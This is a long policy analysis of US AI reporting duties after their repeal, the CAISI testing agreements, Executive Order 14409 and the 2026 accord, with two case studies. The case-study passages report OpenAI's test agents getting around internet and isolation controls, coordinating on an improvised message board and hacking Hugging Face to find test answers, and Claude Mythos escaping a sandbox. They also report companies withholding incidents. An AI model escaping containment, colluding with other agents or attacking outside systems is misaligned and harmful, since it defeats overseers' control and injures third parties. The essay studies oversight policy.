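The end of the reporting duty on 20 January 2025 was a natural experiment, meaning that one condition changed without anyone having designed a trial. Officials should have known less afterwards if the duty had been drawing out information companies preferred to withhold, and about as much as before if it had only duplicated voluntary sharing.

The repeal is a poor test of mandatory reporting. It ended the requirement for every company on the same day, so no similar group kept reporting for comparison. BIS never published the reports, so outsiders can't tell what information the government stopped receiving. A new administration took office that day, and companies may have changed what they shared to suit its priorities. Models also became much more capable, which gave officials more reason to ask for access and companies more reason to offer it. The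 European Union and California introduced rules that refer to companies' safety policies, so not everything companies published after the repeal was voluntary.

The comparison probably also understates what the duty would have provided if it had continued. At the 2023 pace of growth, the first models would have crossed the compute threshold around the end of 2024. If they did, Trump ended the duty about when finished models began to fall under it.

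OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in August 2024, five months before the repeal, but Google, Microsoft and xAI had not. The claim of duplication could therefore be roughly right about OpenAI and Anthropic but wrong about the others.

### What carried on

The US AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

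On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Most of these probably came after the repeal, since by late October 2024 the institute had finished only one pre-release test of an advanced model.

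Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of the ordinary version mainly show whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Without the safeguards, testers can measure what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or found a way around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which should help when the correct answers to a test are secret.

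Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. This is an advantage over the 2023 duty, because section 705 of the DPA would have made it hard for BIS to share companies' answers with other agencies.

CAISI also provided one of the benefits that defenders of the reporting duty had claimed for it. Under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. A developer with an alarming result knew whom to call, although no law required the developer to call.

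Companies kept publishing safety reports too. Anthropic issued general risk reports in February and August 2026, and another on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. So the repeal probably deprived officials of little information about what OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models could do.

### What lapsed

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had neither a reporting duty nor an announced testing agreement with CAISI for fifteen and a half months after the repeal. They may have shared information informally, but they could choose what to share and when.

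xAI showed how easily a voluntary promise can fail. In 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Its safety framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, pointed out.

xAI also weakened the framework itself. In a February 2025 draft, it had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations. The August version had no commitment to outside testing of safeguards, and it changed the other promise to "we may notify". The draft had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the ones in the draft.

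If Grok 4 was above the compute threshold, the 2023 order would have required xAI to send its red-team results to BIS regardless of what its own framework promised. The lack of a public document doesn't prove that officials saw nothing, but a legal duty could have given them more information in a case like this.

The larger loss was probably the information that had been newest in 2024. CAISI's agreements cover testing models, and a test can't show what a company plans to train next, where all its computing clusters are, or how many employees can copy its weights. The government took a step towards collecting some security information on 5 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president issued a memorandum telling several agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information. But companies did not have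 to answer the agencies.

### How firmly companies promised to inform governments

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion covers promises to share information with governments and other companies. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention such sharing, 10% if it barely does, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, 75% for detailed treatment with minor gaps, 90% for excellent treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may".

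| Company | Score | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | To notify the US government if a model needs protections above the company's second safety level, and to share concerns about weapons capabilities with AI safety institutes |
| G42 | 90% | To give detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates, and to share intelligence about threats with industry |
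| Amazon | 75% | To share information about threats with government agencies and other developers |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | To share listed kinds of information with "appropriate government authorities" |
| OpenAI | 10% | To work with government and industry, without specifying what it would share |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. G42 had one of the two highest scores, but it promised its detailed information to another government, so its score is of little use to American officials. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework.

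The scores measure what companies had committed to in writing, and some companies shared more than they had promised. OpenAI scored 10% because its framework hardly mentioned sharing, although it had been giving the US government access to its models since 2024. But a company that has promised little can stop sharing without breaking a commitment.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published its reasons at length. Six other companies had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. One was Inflection, which had also signed the July 2023 White House commitments.

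### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a new order on AI security on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model alarmed officials. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government's access could start more than 30 days before public release, because trusted partners may get a model well before the public does. News reports such as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described the access as 30 days before public release.

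Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer therefore has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas under the 2023 order it could work out from its own compute whether it had to report. The 2026 order also states that this section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

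An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days of access. Trump declined to sign it because of concerns about slowing innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive change in the signed version was the length of the access period. The firm also noted that the order did not mention a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, which the administration had proposed exploring about six months earlier.

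*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from specialists at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They welcomed the order but found several gaps. One was that a test of cyber capabilities could miss models that are dangerous in other ways, such as by helping with biological weapons or greatly speeding up AI research. O'Brien added that companies use their best models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The 2023 duty was stronger on both points because it covered biological dangers and applied to training a model whether or not the company meant to release it.

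Their colleague Theo Bearman worried that evaluations would have too little time, since outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Bearman also wanted the framework to state how companies should act on the government's findings before releasing a model more widely, which the 2023 order had not specified.

#### A framework that few people could read

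Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The rules of the 2023 system had been public, although companies' answers were kept secret.

Much of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which quoted people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. They described a framework that covers only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release. A covered model must also be state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. Officials from various agencies would review the model, with no single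 office in charge.

Excluding open models leaves a serious gap, because early warning is especially valuable when a release can't be reversed. The 2023 reporting duty made no exception for them.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get than testing an early one. But it leaves less time to patch software or prepare other defences, and the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

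Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory. A month later, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), they still had basic questions about how to contact the government and who would see their models. According to one source, the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one. CAISI had been a clear point of contact in May, but by September the new framework had made it less clear whom to contact. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

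### Whether companies could really refuse

Every company could legally decline the June framework, but critics on the left and right doubted that this right meant much in practice.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites events from June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after the administration agreed. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model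 evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, also saw a disguised licensing system. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, he predicted that the system would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said more mildly that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

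If the critics are right, the arrangement under Trump in 2026 was close to the reverse of the one under Biden in 2023, when companies had to report but officials had no clear power to halt a model. By 2026, companies no longer had to report, but officials had shown that they could take a model off the market.

This also makes the natural experiment harder to interpret, because we can't tell from the access companies gave in the summer of 2026 what they would have shared without pressure. Their response does suggest that officials can persuade a developer to delay a model when the developer has just seen what happened to a competitor. BIS had no such example to point to in 2024.

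### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was the administration's new term for AI. The White House later listed xAI as SpaceX.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that each company should set up.

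1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

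The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends anything to the government. The accord can still make companies more careful, as the 2023 duty might have done through deterrence, but under the accord the company hires the people who check its work.

The accord created no new legal requirements, though its text allows for the measures to become law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

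In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The commitments remained voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that no date had been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit had not begun.

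The table compares these arrangements with the reporting duty.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | What the government gets | When | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2024–25 | Developers above the compute threshold and owners of large clusters | Training plans, security details, test results, cluster locations | From the planning stage | No company it covers |
| CAISI agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced | Before and after release | Any company |
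| Executive Order 14409 | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities | Access to a nearly finished model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Any company, at least in law |
| September accord | Six signatories | No reports | First deadlines in December 2026 | Any company |

### Did officials want the reports back?

The government may have regretted giving up the information. Less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump was asking many of the same companies for early access to their models. The draft order would have given officials three times as long with each model, which suggests that some of them wanted more access.

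The June order left out most of what BIS had collected, including training plans, cluster locations and the security of model weights. It also did not revive the idea of a national reporting standard. If officials had badly missed the BIS reports, they would probably have asked for at least some of this. They seem to have wanted to learn directly what a new model could do in a cyberattack. They would have learned this only second-hand from a written answer to BIS, and only if the developer had run the right tests.

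The other reading is that access to a model is better than a report about it. METR's reviews of Anthropic offer some support, because they show how much a reader can miss by relying on a company's own account. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined a section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

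METR later reviewed the same part of Anthropic's August report, this time with a private version and extensive internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An official who had only the written report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

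These cases don't show that testing a model can replace a report, though. METR needed internal data as well as a model, and it could find the weak points in Anthropic's reasoning only after Anthropic had written that reasoning down. Officials would probably do best with both a report of what a company believes and enough access to check whether the company is right. CAISI's testing was probably a better source than the BIS survey on dangerous capabilities, but it provided little information about training plans or security.

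### What outside evaluators may publish

When a company gives access voluntarily, it sets the conditions. Stelling and colleagues checked whether 12 companies' frameworks promised to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression, and all 12 scored 0%.

Anthropic has given METR more access than most companies give anyone. In early 2026, it gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR could comment publicly on what Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). METR found the report's evidence generally clear.

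The conditions on sharing mattered more that November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

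That is a reasonable concern, since rivals would benefit from a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that something was missing. But much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

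A confidential report to the government could avoid this problem. BIS could have used section 705 to demand the kind of evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment. But BIS would have had to think to ask for it, because section 4.2(a) did not clearly require companies to report how much AI was speeding up their own research.

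## How the government was warned in two cases from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three months later, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps with little human help. The agents got onto the internet and broke into another company. Anthropic warned the government before general release, but OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack only after the victim had contacted the authorities.

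Defenders of the reporting duty said it would give officials early warning and a channel for emergencies. Both cases happened after the repeal, so testing those claims means assuming that BIS had put its proposed rule into force, Congress had renewed the DPA authority behind it, and the models were above the compute threshold. Companies would then have sent notices on 15 January, 15 April and 15 July 2026, each covering training planned for the next six months. If BIS had sent its questions on the same days, the answers would have been due on 14 February, 15 May and 14 August.

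### Claude Mythos Preview

Federal officials knew about Mythos by April, when Anthropic announced it publicly. They could have known sooner through Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI, which covered models before release.

In one test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, and then found a way to reach the wider internet.

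California's new AI law would not have required Anthropic to report that result, because it excludes behaviour that a safety test sets out to provoke. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which they can submit confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Such a summary could have mentioned Mythos, but it would have gone to the state government, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) complained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some state laws restrict what states may do with such information.

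Under the old duty, BIS would probably have learned by January that Anthropic was working on a large new model. If Anthropic had results from its tests of the model's hacking ability by 14 February, BIS would have received them at least six weeks before the announcement. If the results came later, the next routine answers were not due until 15 May, by which time the model was already in the news.

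The lack of a power to halt models made no difference to this release, because Anthropic had decided against it without an order. Over the next two months, the government responded with new CAISI testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 and export controls on two Anthropic models.

The Mythos case supports the sceptics' view that the government did not need a legal duty to get the warning. It is an easy case for them, though, because Anthropic had made the firmest written promises of any large American developer to inform the government. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for a company's technical skill. A developer with a less impressive problem and a launch date to meet would have had weaker reasons to warn the government.

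Defenders of mandatory reporting can still plausibly argue that officials who had followed Anthropic's training plans since January would have had a response ready by April. But advance notice of a large model would not by itself have produced a plan, and the 2023 order did not require BIS to write one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The other case began with several internal research models that OpenAI started training in May and June 2026 and never intended to sell. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and, in many cases, apart from each other.

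An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the company's security staff opened an investigation, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. But the investigation's leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

OpenAI was running a difficult test of hacking ability at the time, with its usual safeguards reduced to measure what the models could do. Some agents got stuck, looked for the answers elsewhere, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also reached a customer's application on the cloud computing service Modal, as a Modal executive confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

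The damage was limited, but Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it could have been much worse if the agents had got into a hospital or a power grid.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. Hugging Face's co-founder gave the dates of the attack in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), and the date of the White House briefing comes from Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

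| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the old duty would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | | Notice of training planned to mid-October |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for others | |
| 15 May | | Answers to BIS's questions |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and forbidden internet access | |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage | |
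| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 15 July | | Notice of training planned to mid-January |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack | |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | |
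| 23 July | A White House official says Trump's technology adviser has had a briefing | |
| 14 August | | Answers to BIS's questions |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report | |

### How the news reached Washington

The first warning to any authority seems to have come from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentioned a report to law enforcement without naming an agency. Booth wrote that the company had gone to local police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* summarised a Reuters report that the company had contacted the FBI. It may have done both, but either way the authorities had a report of an attack and did not know that an American AI company had caused it.

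Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and that it then told Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI says the company gave a different account, that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, the attack had ended days before OpenAI found out.

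It is less clear when OpenAI told the federal government. Its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) did not name any US agency it had notified. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether the company had disclosed the matter to federal authorities. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, as KQED reported, that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but gave no date. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, two days after the public announcement. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees only after the announcement.

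Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later. An emergency channel might have helped during those three days. Only a few companies in the world were likely to be testing agents that capable, and an official with a contact at each could have called them all on the afternoon of the announcement to ask whether the agent was theirs. OpenAI's agents were still moving through its internal network, and a call might have stopped them sooner.

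But CAISI already had testing agreements with five leading developers and could have made the same calls without a reporting duty. OpenAI might also have answered in good faith that it knew of no problem.

### What officials could not stop

After the announcement, the White House monitored the situation but had no clear authority to order OpenAI to shut down an internal model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such a shutdown when a model takes risky actions its developer did not intend.

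OpenAI did much of what a shutdown order would have demanded. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, and later locked away the research model and delayed some of its other training. A power to halt would have been most useful between late May and 11 July, after OpenAI had seen warning signs and before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Officials didn't know about the warning signs then, so they couldn't have used the power even if they'd had it.

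The government did have informal power over OpenAI's next product, since the company was seeking approval to release its most powerful model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington that week to press for a quick release. Axios described this model as the one that had just hacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI said the same day that no model planned for an upcoming release had been involved.

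If OpenAI was right, that power applied to a different model from the one that posed the danger in July. A company has a reason to keep officials happy when it wants to sell a model, but this was a research model being used inside the company. Executive Order 14409 has the same limitation.

The old duty also covered models that a developer never meant to release, so BIS should have known about the research models. If OpenAI had planned the May and June runs by January, they should have appeared in that month's notice, which would have covered training up to mid-July. Otherwise they should have appeared in the April notice. Officials would have learned that OpenAI was building a powerful model that it might never have mentioned in public, which is the strongest evidence for the defenders in the two cases.

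### Why the quarterly reports would have come too late

The government could have known that a model existed without knowing that it had escaped from a test. OpenAI's answers to BIS would have been due on 15 May, three days after the first unauthorised message and before anyone at the company had noticed a problem. The next notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI could have waited until 14 August to give detailed answers, about eleven weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs and 24 days after the company told the public.

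Even the August answers might have left out the escape, because section 4.2(a) did not require companies to report incidents. OpenAI could have reported its models' scores on the hacking test without saying that some of the agents had escaped to look for the test's answers. BIS could have asked about the escape directly, but by then newspapers had already reported it.

The earlier answers might have helped if an unusually good reader at BIS had seen the security section and asked how OpenAI kept its test systems separate from the internet. Even then, OpenAI's reply might have reassured BIS. California's complaint accuses the company of telling the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had got out. A company that had misjudged its own defences would probably have described them to BIS in much the same way.

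Internal confusion like OpenAI's is a problem for any reporting rule. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. If the people handling the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May, the lawyer filling in a form for BIS probably wouldn't have known either. A duty to report might have made someone ask other teams, which could have improved safety even if no official read the report, though how much it would have helped here is a guess.

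The August answers could still have been useful. They would have arrived 12 days before OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI would have risked prosecution if it had wilfully refused to give them. But BIS, an export-control agency, would have had to keep them confidential, so they would not have helped a hospital's security team, for example, prepare its defences. OpenAI's public announcement, though delayed, reached every company that might need to defend itself. Security experts told Axios that openly available models would be able to carry out similar attacks within months, and that organisations could prepare by limiting what their own AI agents can reach and logging what those agents do.

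### Why California received no required report

California's reporting law for frontier developers, in force since 1 January 2026, has a much shorter deadline of 15 days after discovery. But at a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law mostly covers incidents in which someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs.

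Arnold and Llerena were a little less certain of the answer. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and the agents may have done that. But the deception must also show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. They objected that a company may be unable to tell whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

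A 15-day deadline would have made a large difference if the law had covered loss of control without injury. If the 15 days had started with OpenAI's late-May observations, a report would have been due in the first half of June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If they had started on 19 July, it would have been due on 3 August, nearly two weeks after the public announcement. The benefit therefore depends on whether the company recognises the first signs as reportable, and OpenAI's managers apparently didn't.

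OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had just avoided having to file a report.

### The incidents OpenAI did not volunteer

OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face attack the day after it made the connection, and published a long technical account five weeks later. From this incident alone, a sceptic could reasonably say that voluntary disclosure had worked, if a little late, but OpenAI's other incidents make that harder to argue.

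Mission Local reported that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. According to Fortune (2026), researchers inferred from the evidence that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the takeover and shut the agents down. The company had apparently decided not to disclose the incident. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the company acknowledged six more cases. The attorney general's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

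The figure of 80 cases needs some care because it comes from the opponent in a lawsuit, and the cases may range from an agent visiting a forbidden web page to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But if even a tenth of them were serious, officials relying on OpenAI's public statements would have had a very incomplete picture for most of the summer.

In the German case, quarterly reports might also have informed BIS before the press did. Answers due on 14 August would have arrived about three weeks before Reuters' story, though they would have covered the case only if BIS had asked a broad enough question.

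The complaint supports mandatory reporting less than its defenders might expect. California subpoenaed documents from OpenAI, and says the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. BIS had a similar power to demand documents and might have met the same resistance. A subpoena can take months to enforce, which makes it useless in an emergency, even if the delay is tolerable for a study of an industry.

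Outside investigators had limits too. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. That period excluded the May warning signs and most of the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. Mission Local reported that the researchers had also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A government inspector using section 705 would not have needed OpenAI's consent to examine the warning signs or the later activity.

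### What kind of report would have helped

After a panel discussion in August, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy work at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded from the summer's events that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold wanted mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate, more visibility into models that companies use internally, and a government response prepared before the next major incident.

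The German case supports Arnold's verdict on voluntary reports. The Mythos case doesn't, but a system that depends on companies choosing to report will sometimes work. Arnold's remedy also shows that the old duty fell far short of what was needed in the OpenAI case. The duty gave officials information about internal models and a power to investigate, but it provided for neither prompt incident reports nor a plan for responding to them.

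Arnold and Llerena thought only the most severe incidents needed a rapid response from the authorities. For many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, a company could send a short notice at once and a fuller report after it had the problem under control. Regular reports on internal models would also put less pressure on companies to rush their testing before a launch. These points partly support BIS's quarterly timetable, which would have suited the follow-up report well enough but did not provide for the short notice.

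Some politicians reached similar views, including Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents (Fortune, 2026). By September, Congress had still not passed a law defining an AI incident or establishing who should investigate one, according to Axios.

### How much two cases can prove

The German incident shows that leading developers do not always volunteer what officials would want to know. The 2023 duty, on the timetable BIS proposed, could not have been relied on to warn of a sudden danger, as the Hugging Face case shows.

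These two cases can't show how often either system would fail, because both became public through disclosure. Anthropic announced Mythos, and Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken in. An escape that no victim detected and no company mentioned would be missing from the count. In July, KQED named Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had not revealed any similar events, but warned that some might still have happened, and Meta disclosed one within days.

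Both cases also concern hacking, where the target can sometimes detect the attack and report it. Hugging Face had a capable security team, which stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. If a model had instead helped someone design a pathogen, there might have been no similar team to notice, and the developer's own tests could have been the only early warning. A reporting duty would have mattered more in that situation, but neither case from 2026 shows how well it would have worked.

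## Whether later law built on the order

California and New York both copied the order's compute threshold, but neither state asked developers for training plans or cluster locations, which were probably the newest information BIS had received. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the order had also invoked, to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its AI.

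Defenders and critics both said the order set a precedent, but they could have meant several things. To a lawyer, a precedent is usually a court decision that later courts follow, and the order produced none because no court ruled on the reporting duty before Trump ended it. A precedent can also be a reading of a statute that people come to accept, such as the view that the DPA covers AI, or a model that other lawmakers copy.

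### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

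The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that Biden's order both hurt and helped Anthropic's case. The order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all. But it used Title VII of the act, which includes the section 705 power to demand information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can force a company to supply something. Even if the act covers AI, not every demand on an AI company is necessarily lawful.

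The government regularly uses one part of Title I to have its orders, including orders for software, filled before others. The dispute was about the title's broader, largely untested powers to make a company accept a contract or to allocate services on conditions the president chooses.

Whether these powers would have worked depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who helped write the Institute for Law & AI's memo on the powers, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

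If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the government's case would have been weaker. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act doesn't clearly let the government order a product that a company doesn't make. The Commerce Department's rules let companies refuse such orders unless the department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also have violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, though the law on that is unsettled.

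The argument matters for AI safety because the same wording could be used to weaken or strengthen safeguards. In 2026, officials wanted to use it to remove some. If it lets a president set the conditions on which a company supplies an AI service, a later president could try to use it to demand stronger ones. Neil Chilson had warned Congress in 2024 that the reporting duty would encourage presidents to regulate the economy on their own, and many Republicans had called the duty overreach. Two years later, a Republican administration threatened to use a far more coercive part of the same act.

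Biden's order probably contributed only a little to this. Agencies already used the DPA to buy software, so the Pentagon had a reasonable argument that the act covered AI even without the order. Courts also give more weight to settled practice than to a brief experiment. In the 1952 steel-mills case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a long, unbroken practice that Congress knew about and never questioned could help define a president's powers. The reporting duty, by contrast, lasted a year, members of Congress attacked it, and the next president ended it.

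Hegseth might not have needed to win in court because, as Rozenshtein noted, the threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported. The case was about the designation, so it did not settle how far the DPA applies to AI.

### The DPA's uncertain future in Congress

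Most of the DPA's powers, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it let them lapse in October and November 2025.

That lapse would have weakened the reporting duty even if Biden's order had survived. Under the timetable BIS proposed, companies would have owed a notice on 15 October 2025, when BIS would have had no power under section 705 to require one. Companies might still have reported, but only voluntarily.

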